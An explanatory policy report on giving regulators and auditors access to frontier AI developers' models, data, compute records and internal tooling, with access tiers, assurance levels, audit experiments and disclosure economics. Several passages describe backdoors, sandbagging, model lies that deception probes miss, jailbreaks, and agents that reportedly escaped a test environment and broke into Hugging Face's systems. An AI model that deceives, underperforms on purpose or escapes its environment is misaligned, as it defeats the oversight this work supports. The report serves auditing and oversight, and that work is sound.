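# Mandated and incentivised access to the technical infrastructure of high-impact AI systems

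## What access to AI infrastructure means

The company that develops an advanced AI model, here called the developer, keeps the trained model, its training data, records of the computing power it consumed and the results of internal tests on its own servers. Customers see only a chat window or a software connection. Outside examiners, such as regulators, auditors and academic researchers, need some of this material to verify the developer's claims or look for dangers its staff have missed, and for the most part only the developer can provide it. The problem arises both for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and for narrower systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail.

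Outside examiners usually get little access at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who offer more do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, August 2024) found that the EU, the UK and the US had all endorsed outside safety research without requiring developers to give outside researchers access. A government can impose an access mandate, which is a legal duty to give a named outsider specified access, with a penalty for refusal. It can also offer an access incentive, which is a benefit, such as legal protection, a contract or money, for a developer that gives access it could lawfully refuse.

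### One model, from training to deployment

A developer trains a language model by running an enormous body of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An examiner worried about biological weapons might ask what share of the training data covers dual-use topics (useful for both medicine and weapons) and how much of that material got past the filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts both items in the middle of three tiers of disclosure. The examiner might also want checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and records of how much compute (the processing power needed to train, run or test a model) each training run used. Brundage and colleagues list a reconciliation of declared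 compute with logged compute among the things an auditor may ask for. A gap between the two could point to an undisclosed training run.

The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests and tests it using a harness, software that gives the model tasks and tools, such as a web browser, and scores the outcome. An examiner could ask for the harness, the transcripts and the scoring rules. In one case that Charnock and colleagues mention, OpenAI provided less detail to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Another common request is for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. When the ordinary version declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the examiner cannot easily tell whether it is unable to explain or is refusing because of its training.

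Employees often start using a model well before the public does. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model arise in this period, and that they depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, a test of the finished model cannot examine what an earlier version did inside the company. For this period, the useful things to request are access to monitoring systems, incident records and interviews with staff.

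Outside evaluators get access shortly before release, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model and receive its replies. The length of access matters as much as the means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week.

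After release, the object of study changes again, because the public uses the model together with standing instructions, content filters and other software, and the developer can alter any of these without telling anyone. An examiner might now ask for the exact production version, usage logs and user complaints. If something goes wrong, these requests become urgent and the developer's control over them becomes obvious. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information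 from their report.

A developer's internal tooling consists of harnesses, logs, monitoring systems, agent software and compute records. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of non-public material, including this tooling as well as board minutes, escalation emails and casual conversations with employees.

An examiner also needs compute, because running many tests on a large model is expensive. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat access, data and compute as separate things an auditor needs, and find that more of one can sometimes make up for less of another, depending on the audit's purpose. In their experiments, "data" means the number of queries the auditor may send, and "compute" means the size of the detection model the auditor trains.

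### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers usually classify access to the model itself by how much of its inner workings the examiner can see. With black-box access, the examiner sees only its inputs and outputs. A typical request would be to submit 10,000 job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and record which ones the system shortlists.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or reasoning text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one, and many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A grey-box examiner might ask for the probability of each token in a particular dangerous answer, even if the model has never given it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce exactly that text. If the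 chance is 1 in 10,000, a black-box examiner would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

White-box access lets the examiner inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a request. An examiner might ask to record the activations in every layer while the model answers a set of questions, then use them to train a detector that distinguishes the model's lies from its honest replies. Charnock and colleagues point out that an examiner can do such work on site, or through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the examiner need not take away a copy of the model.

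Researchers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning text as grey-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box and place limited access to activations under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as possession of logs, system prompts and records of an agent's tool use, and its typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys another company's model. Treating reasoning text as grey-box seems better wherever a developer hides the raw reasoning from ordinary customers, since an examiner then needs special permission to read it. A statute or contract that promised only "grey-box access" would invite a dispute, so it is safer to name the specific items.

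Writers also disagree about what level of access each group typically gets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists white-box access as typical for a developer's own teams, grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, grey-box or white-box for regulators, and black-box for academics, civil society and users. This seems to overstate the access outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues say black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes an external regulator investigating after the fact as a typical black-box investigator.

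An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who works inside the developer's offices or systems on a continuing basis. This role fits the scheme badly because much of the access it provides is to people and documents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It offered this partly as a substitute for publication, because it considers details of compute and training commercially sensitive.

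### Oversight, competition and research

People seek access to AI infrastructure for largely unrelated reasons. An oversight examiner checking whether a system is safe, fair or lawful needs deep access for a limited time and the freedom to report the result. A rival might be a start-up that builds customer-service software on a developer's model and competes with the developer's own product. It needs a cheap, dependable API for years, but doesn't need internal records such as safety committee minutes.

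Publicly funded research is a third case, where the obstacle is often money. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the cost of robust experiments shut some researchers out, and that some developers responded by offering subsidised API access. In California, the Governor of California (2025) announced that a consortium called CalCompute will develop a framework for a public computing cluster. Such a cluster gives researchers processing power but does not let them inspect developers' models.

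The purposes of access overlap. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill that created CalCompute describes the computing cluster as supporting both AI research and safety testing. The overlap between oversight and competition is a bigger problem. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access can be enough to distil a frontier model, that is, to train another model to imitate it, so a developer has some reason to see an examiner as a potential competitor. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, reported in October 2026 that AI companies and evaluators were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Oversight is the main concern here, and access for rivals and researchers matters mainly as a source of precedents and risks.

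### Which systems count as high-impact

Legislatures do not want every firm that trains a model to be audited, so each law needs a rule for identifying high-impact systems. The rules in force or enacted use training compute, the developer's revenue, or the system's use.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Other route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | No threshold | European Commission may designate a model |
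| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for most duties | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties, including audits | None |
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | No threshold | No threshold | Use in areas such as hiring, credit and policing |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but outside both state laws. The EU rule is also more flexible. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and requires it to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. According to the Latham & Watkins guide *California Assumes Role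 as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California uses compute to decide whether a company is a "frontier developer". Most of the obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are defined by revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same approach in New York and Illinois.

Compute appeals to legislators because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Recital 111* of the EU Act treats it as an approximation. Brundage and colleagues warn that early rules focused on the initial phase of training, while reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and the compute a model uses when it answers have both grown in importance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards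 the total, but it excludes the compute used to answer. Brundage and colleagues prefer a definition based on performance, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They concede that proxies are easier to administer, and that their definition would miss a specialised system with one dangerous skill and poor general scores.

A compute threshold misses most decision systems. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a type of statistical scoring system that needs a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. Vadlamani and colleagues recount how the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, and how the developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness. Such a system is high-impact because of the decision that depends on it, so a law can cover it only by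 naming the use.

### From free choice to direct order

Access duties vary in strength as well as in scope. At the weakest end, the developer chooses whether to give access and on what terms. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, observed that companies keep considerable control in embedded evaluation over what outsiders see and what reaches the public. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

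A government can encourage developers to give access without requiring it, as the EU does with its code of practice. Developers may decline to sign the code and show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign commit to giving some access for independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors. In return, they get some legal certainty, because the European Commission presents the code as a way to demonstrate compliance.

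A condition of sale or licence puts more pressure on companies, because those that refuse access are shut out of the market. Many products need a CE mark before a manufacturer can sell them in the EU, and for high-risk products, Brundage and colleagues explain, an accredited outside body must first review the design and test the product. Illinois has adopted a condition that works like a licence but requires little access. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee.

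Developers cannot opt out of a direct order. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and access to the models, with fines for those who refuse. But a legal duty can still let the developer set the practical terms of access. The Illinois General Assembly entitles the auditors of large frontier developers, from 2028, to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but allows the developer to restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditors to read everything on its premises.

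## What each kind of access lets an examiner find

Illinois will entitle auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary", which leaves auditors and developers to argue over what is necessary. The answer depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor can tell whether a hiring model favours men over women from the model's answers alone, given enough of them. To find an unannounced training run, the auditor needs the developer's own records, because the evidence exists nowhere else.

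### The case for looking inside the model

Much of the debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Charnock and colleagues, Casper among them, draw on it for two objections to testing a model through its outputs. An examiner can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the examiner's technique for drawing out the model's capabilities. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and backdoors (secret triggers for behaviour that the model otherwise never shows). Suppose a trigger is one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 1.25 × 10^14 such sequences, and an examiner who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. An examiner with white-box access can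 also search in other ways, such as altering the model's activations directly and checking whether the behaviour appears.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument with an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to pursue a secret objective and other teams try to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, and a team with only API access did not. This is suggestive, but the comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Goyal and colleagues also cite *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2026), in which deception detectors that read a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that did not.

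### Varying access, data and compute together

These comparisons vary only the auditor's level of access. Goyal and colleagues varied access together with two other resources, the number of queries (data) and the size of the auditor's detector (compute).

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer, and higher levels add the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. For every combination of access, data and compute, the researchers trained a probe 64 times with different random choices and scored it on cases not used in training.

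Combinations of query count and access depth that earn the same score form a contour. If one contour includes both many queries with little access and few queries with deep access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If extra queries never improve the score, they are no substitute for access. The contour shows only what this type of probe can achieve, and a better method might score higher with the same resources.

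### Measuring bias

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average prediction for another. If a model shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one, so that the gaps varied widely. The probe learned from 1,155 of these models and estimated the gap for 253 new ones, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

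They measured success by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimates and the true values:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated gap − true gap|

An auditor who estimates a gap of 0.15 as 0.12 is off by 0.03. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these errors over all estimates. Deeper access reduced MAE by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more parameters (adjustable numbers), and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. These figures come from the best of the 64 runs for each combination, so they slightly overstate the auditor's accuracy.

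The result makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, and the main difficulty in measuring it is sampling error. If an auditor counts decisions, with half the queries from each group and a selection rate near 50% in both, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. Looking at hidden layers does little to reduce this error. For hiring and credit systems, a generous query allowance is therefore probably more useful than access to the model's internals.

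However, the experiment used only one definition of fairness. The dispute over COMPAS centred on false positives, defendants whom the tool marked as likely to reoffend but who did not. An auditor can't calculate the false positive rate from any number of the tool's outputs alone, because that also requires records of whether the defendants reoffended.

### Catching a developer that swaps the answers

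A black-box fairness audit also relies on the answers being genuine. A developer could make a biased lending model look fair by replacing the model's rejection of one applicant with its acceptance of a similar one. In their second task, Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more small classifiers and trained a probe to spot such substitutions. To make the fraud hard to detect, they chose substitutes that were close to the real inputs and received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

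The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The total, about 0.69, is far from reliable, although the average includes very poorly resourced auditors. Extra queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the prediction, and only up to about 100 per model.

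Clumsy fraud is much easier to catch. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence. Such inputs tend to lie close to the model's decision boundary, where its raw score is near zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the fraud almost perfectly.

The simulated developer was also fairly honest in one respect, because it handed over the real activations for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing consistent activations across several layers would be harder than flipping an answer, but that catching it would take a sophisticated probe and many samples. An auditor who runs the model independently, or compares its answers with production logs, avoids much of the problem. For a fairness audit, assurance that the answers are genuine may matter more than white-box access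 itself.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with publicly available weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

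The average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe, was as follows.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer does slightly better than one with thirty times as many transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit comes from the layer closest to the output, so a developer that withheld the other layers would reduce the auditor's performance on this task only a little. Using a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

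Scores differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With 3,000 transcripts, a smaller probe that read only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data made up for missing access. On that model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with a hidden layer. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

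The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the three new settings, a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose a wrong answer to such a question, or misdescribed its own character. The probes did worst on wrong answers, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. On these lies, probes for both models did better with word probabilities than with all the hidden layers.

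This is worrying for dangerous capability tests, since a model that deliberately picks wrong answers about weapons will look harmless. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces that the instruction to deceive leaves in the model's internal state. A model that lies for another reason would not show those traces. Consistent with this, extra training data of the original kind made the probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Access to activations is useful to an examiner who also has varied examples of lying, which are hard to obtain.

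Even a detector that scores very well on familiar lies could be hard for an examiner to use if lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. In the experiment, about half of the replies were lies. If only 100 replies in 100,000 were lies, the same detector would flag 90 of them along with 4,995 honest replies, and someone would have to check all 5,085.

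The study has other limits as a guide to policy. Two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and the third used a single benchmark. Unlike a real auditor, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. "Compute" in the study means only the probe's size, so the finding that more compute often added little does not show how much hardware an auditor needs. Just replaying the transcripts through Llama required two or three large graphics processors. The study also left out fine-tuning, training data and internal documents, which make up much of what auditors ask for.

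### Three levels of access for testing a model

Charnock and colleagues cover more of those items in a scheme that describes what evaluators of dangerous capabilities receive. Its levels combine access to the model, information about the model and time, and each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
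| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, dual-use topics in training, the developer's assertions about its own tests, performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
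| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to the filters | Breakdown of training data, design of agent software, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of the model's abilities. Reading the system prompt can show whether a model failed to answer because it didn't know or because the developer had told it not to.

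Fine-tuning, available from AL2, addresses the same problem more effectively. The evaluator trains the model a little further on examples of the task. If the model then performs a dangerous procedure that it previously refused or got wrong, it probably had the ability before the extra training. Access to word probabilities reduces the random variation in test results, so the evaluator can reach a firm conclusion from fewer samples. This is one of the few cases in which Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly make up for a shortage of time.

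AL3 is for finding behaviour that ordinary testing may miss altogether. Gradients show how small changes to the model or its input would affect the output, and evaluators can use them to steer a search for hidden behaviour. Activations may reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The evidence for this came from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They considered AL2 within reach of frontier companies but described AL3 as experimental.

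The levels are useful shorthand, though each bundles things that a developer could grant separately. AL1 is labelled "minimal information" but includes quite detailed facts about safety filters. The time limits also do little to separate AL1 from AL2. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design their own tests, yet both levels have the same minimum of 20 business days. In practice, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests or repeat ones that failed, so extra documents are of little use to them.

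This scheme is in some tension with the experiments. Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. For example, a backdoor can remain very hard to find by black-box testing even when the evaluator has the full training data. Goyal and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. They can both be right, because the answer varies with the task. It therefore makes sense to establish what an audit is for before negotiating which access to leave out.

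### Four levels of confidence in a company

An evaluator with every item in AL3 could still know very little about the company. Brundage and colleagues instead ask how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the developer as a whole as well as to its models. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can detect | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
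| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled testing, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
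| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The main difference between the levels is how far the auditor has to trust the developer. At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system over an API, reads a limited set of documents and accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers can learn little from this about the company's other models or how its own staff use this one.

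An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff in several departments and examines records of release decisions. It also compares statistical signatures of the audited model and the public one to check that the two models are the same. The auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

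AAL-3 requires little of that trust. The auditor gets white-box access to all models and may examine any system, process or decision over a period of years. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced company or state that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could be used, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. It would involve surprise inspections, several independent audit teams and destructive testing of sample chips.

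AL3 and AAL-3 are easy to confuse, and "level 3 access" in a law could mean either. An AL3 evaluation examines one model in great depth, perhaps for five or six weeks, and would fall well short of AAL-3, which requires years of access to the whole company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that all frontier developers undergo at least AAL-1 audits and that the leading few move up to AAL-2 soon. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from a larger audit market. But their descriptions of what each level misses are frank, and probably more useful to a legislator than their forecasts.

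### Questions that only internal tooling can answer

The upper assurance levels depend much more on access to the developer's internal tooling than on deeper access to any one model. Weights and activations are evidence of what a model can do, but not of which other models the company has trained, how its staff use them or what its managers knew before a release.

Auditors can look for secret training runs by comparing a company's compute capacity with its logs. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips. Over a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which 6.5 million appear in the logs. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 700,000 chip-hours amount to about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With 100,000 chips, the same proportional gap would be big enough to hide the training of a model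 at that threshold. The chips might only have been idle or under repair, but the auditor would know to ask about the missing hours. Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take the developer's word for its compute use.

A language model's scaffolding is the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it try again. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same. An outsider testing whether a model can break into a computer may therefore get a lower score than the developer did because of weaker scaffolding, and be unable to say why. With the developer's scaffolding and transcripts, the outsider can see whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or failed because a tool crashed. The transcripts can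 also reveal that the developer reported only the results it got with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look safer than it is in the hands of someone who can jailbreak it.

Internal tooling is also the only good source on how safeguards perform in use. An examiner with API access can send a thousand harmful requests to a safety filter and count how many it blocks. But to learn how the filter handles real users' requests, and whether anyone follows up the alerts, the examiner needs usage logs, incident records and the threshold at which the filter intervenes.

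Release checklists and records of escalated concerns show whether managers followed the company's own rules, and interviews help show whether staff take those rules seriously. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators needed the logs to work out what a large number of agents had done over several days. Querying the model again would have produced new behaviour, which is a poor guide to what the agents had already done.

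Findings from any of these sources go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the public API automatically. A certificate would specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and would no longer be valid if the developer materially changed either. This approach requires continuing access to the developer's systems, which a few weeks of API access before release can't provide.

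The weakness of internal records is that the developer creates them and usually chooses which ones to show. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pick log entries at random, compare private documents with public statements, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. At the highest level they would add logs that show signs of any tampering. They also think auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

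## Why a developer grants or refuses access

An auditor who counts an unjustified refusal against a company gives it a reason to grant access. Whether that reason is enough depends on how the penalty compares with what the company would lose by opening its files. A simple model compares the two and shows why a fine that sounds large can have no effect.

### Weighing a reward, a penalty and a cost

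Suppose a developer cares only about money and treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million as a loss of $10 million. It will grant access when

B + pF ≥ C

where B is the reward for granting access, p is the probability that the government punishes a refusal, F is the penalty and C is the full cost of access to the developer. That cost includes staff time, any delay to a product's release, the risk that secrets leak, and the damage that the examiner's findings could do to the business. An access incentive raises B, and an access mandate raises pF.

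The figures in the table below are invented. The developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion. Granting access brings it no reward and costs it $30 million, not counting any risk of a leak. The two fines are close to the maximum penalties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Situation | Expected penalty (pF) | Cost (C) | Developer's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
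| A certain fine of $1 million | $1 million | $30 million | Refuse |
| A 10% chance of a fine of 3% of turnover ($600 million) | $60 million | $30 million | Grant |
| The same, plus a 1% risk of a leak that would cost $5 billion | $60 million | $80 million | Refuse |
| The same leak risk, but a 20% chance of the fine | $120 million | $80 million | Grant |
| A 10% chance of the fine, but a leak risk of only 0.2% | $60 million | $40 million | Grant |

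The $1 million fine does not deter refusal even when it is certain, because paying it is $29 million cheaper than giving access. The larger fine deters refusal even with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed. The risk of a leak adds $50 million to the cost of giving access, which makes refusal cheaper again unless the chance of punishment rises above about 13%.

More enforcement and better security both restore access in this example, but improving security serves the public better. With more enforcement, the developer grants access despite an expected loss of $50 million from leaks, and a stolen model could also harm people outside the company. Better security removes most of that expected loss. Findings that damage the developer often benefit everyone else, who may learn that a product is unsafe. A government therefore has good reason to reduce the risk of leaks, and to require access even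 when a developer fears embarrassment.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a developer grants access but withholds some documents. A regulator will notice an outright refusal, but if the developer omits one incriminating incident report from a set of 10,000 documents, the chance that anyone notices and proves it might be 1%. The expected penalty is then $6 million, and disclosing the report could easily cost the company more than that in lost contracts. A fine large enough to make a developer grant access may therefore be much too small to make it hand over every document.

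### Which developers refuse first

Granting access would cost each of three hypothetical developers $30 million in staff and delay. A careful one expects no damaging findings, an average one expects findings that would cost it another $40 million, and a reckless one, which has concealed a serious incident, expects to lose another $400 million. Their total costs are $30 million, $70 million and $430 million. A reward of $50 million per developer would attract only the careful one, and a reward of $100 million would also attract the average one. The government would then be spending $200 million to examine the two developers it was least worried about.

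This is a serious objection to relying on incentives, but weak mandates have the same problem. The formula gives a dollar of expected penalty the same effect as a dollar of reward, so an expected penalty of $60 million would also bring in only the careful developer. However, the government can afford much larger penalties than rewards. It would have to pay $430 million to persuade the reckless developer, whereas threatening that developer with a bigger fine costs little if the developer complies. A regulator can also fine a developer that defies a legal duty again or go to court, but a developer that declines an offer has done nothing wrong, and the matter usually ends there.

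A developer's refusal to grant access is poor evidence that it is hiding something, because outsiders cannot tell whether it refused for that reason or to protect its model from theft. The developer with the most valuable model has the most to lose from theft, and it might face a cost of $430 million even if its files contain nothing embarrassing.

### Whether silence counts as bad news

Granting access may be profitable for a developer even without a government reward. If customers assume the worst about secretive developers, a developer that refuses access loses business.

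In 1981 two economists independently worked out when sellers should be expected to disclose information voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that a box without a label is empty. Every seller with anything in the box therefore does best to state the true number, even a monopolist. On this reasoning, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

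Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for what it called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. Its examples include a salesman facing a buyer and a regulated firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker's best strategy is extreme scepticism, and the interested party responds by revealing everything. But this holds only if communication is free and the decision-maker can detect any withholding. A regulator can be suspicious about a missing test report only if it knows that the developer ran the test.

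Access to AI systems meets these conditions badly, because it is expensive and much of what a developer holds is unknown to outsiders. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, analysed what happens when disclosure has a cost that only the company knows. In their model, a company discloses when

x − c ≥ P

where x is its true value, c is the cost of disclosure and P is the value that outsiders assign to a silent company. In equilibrium, P equals the average value of the companies that stay silent. A penalty for silence counts as a negative cost, so it does the same work as pF in the earlier formula.

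Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure harms each developer as much as losing 10 points would. Every developer that scores below 20 will then stay silent. Outsiders will give the silent developers a score of 10, which is their true average, so a developer that scores exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it discloses. A penalty for refusing worth 6 points would reduce the net loss from disclosure to 4 points, and only developers that score below 8 would stay silent. With a penalty worth 10 points, no developer would be better off refusing.

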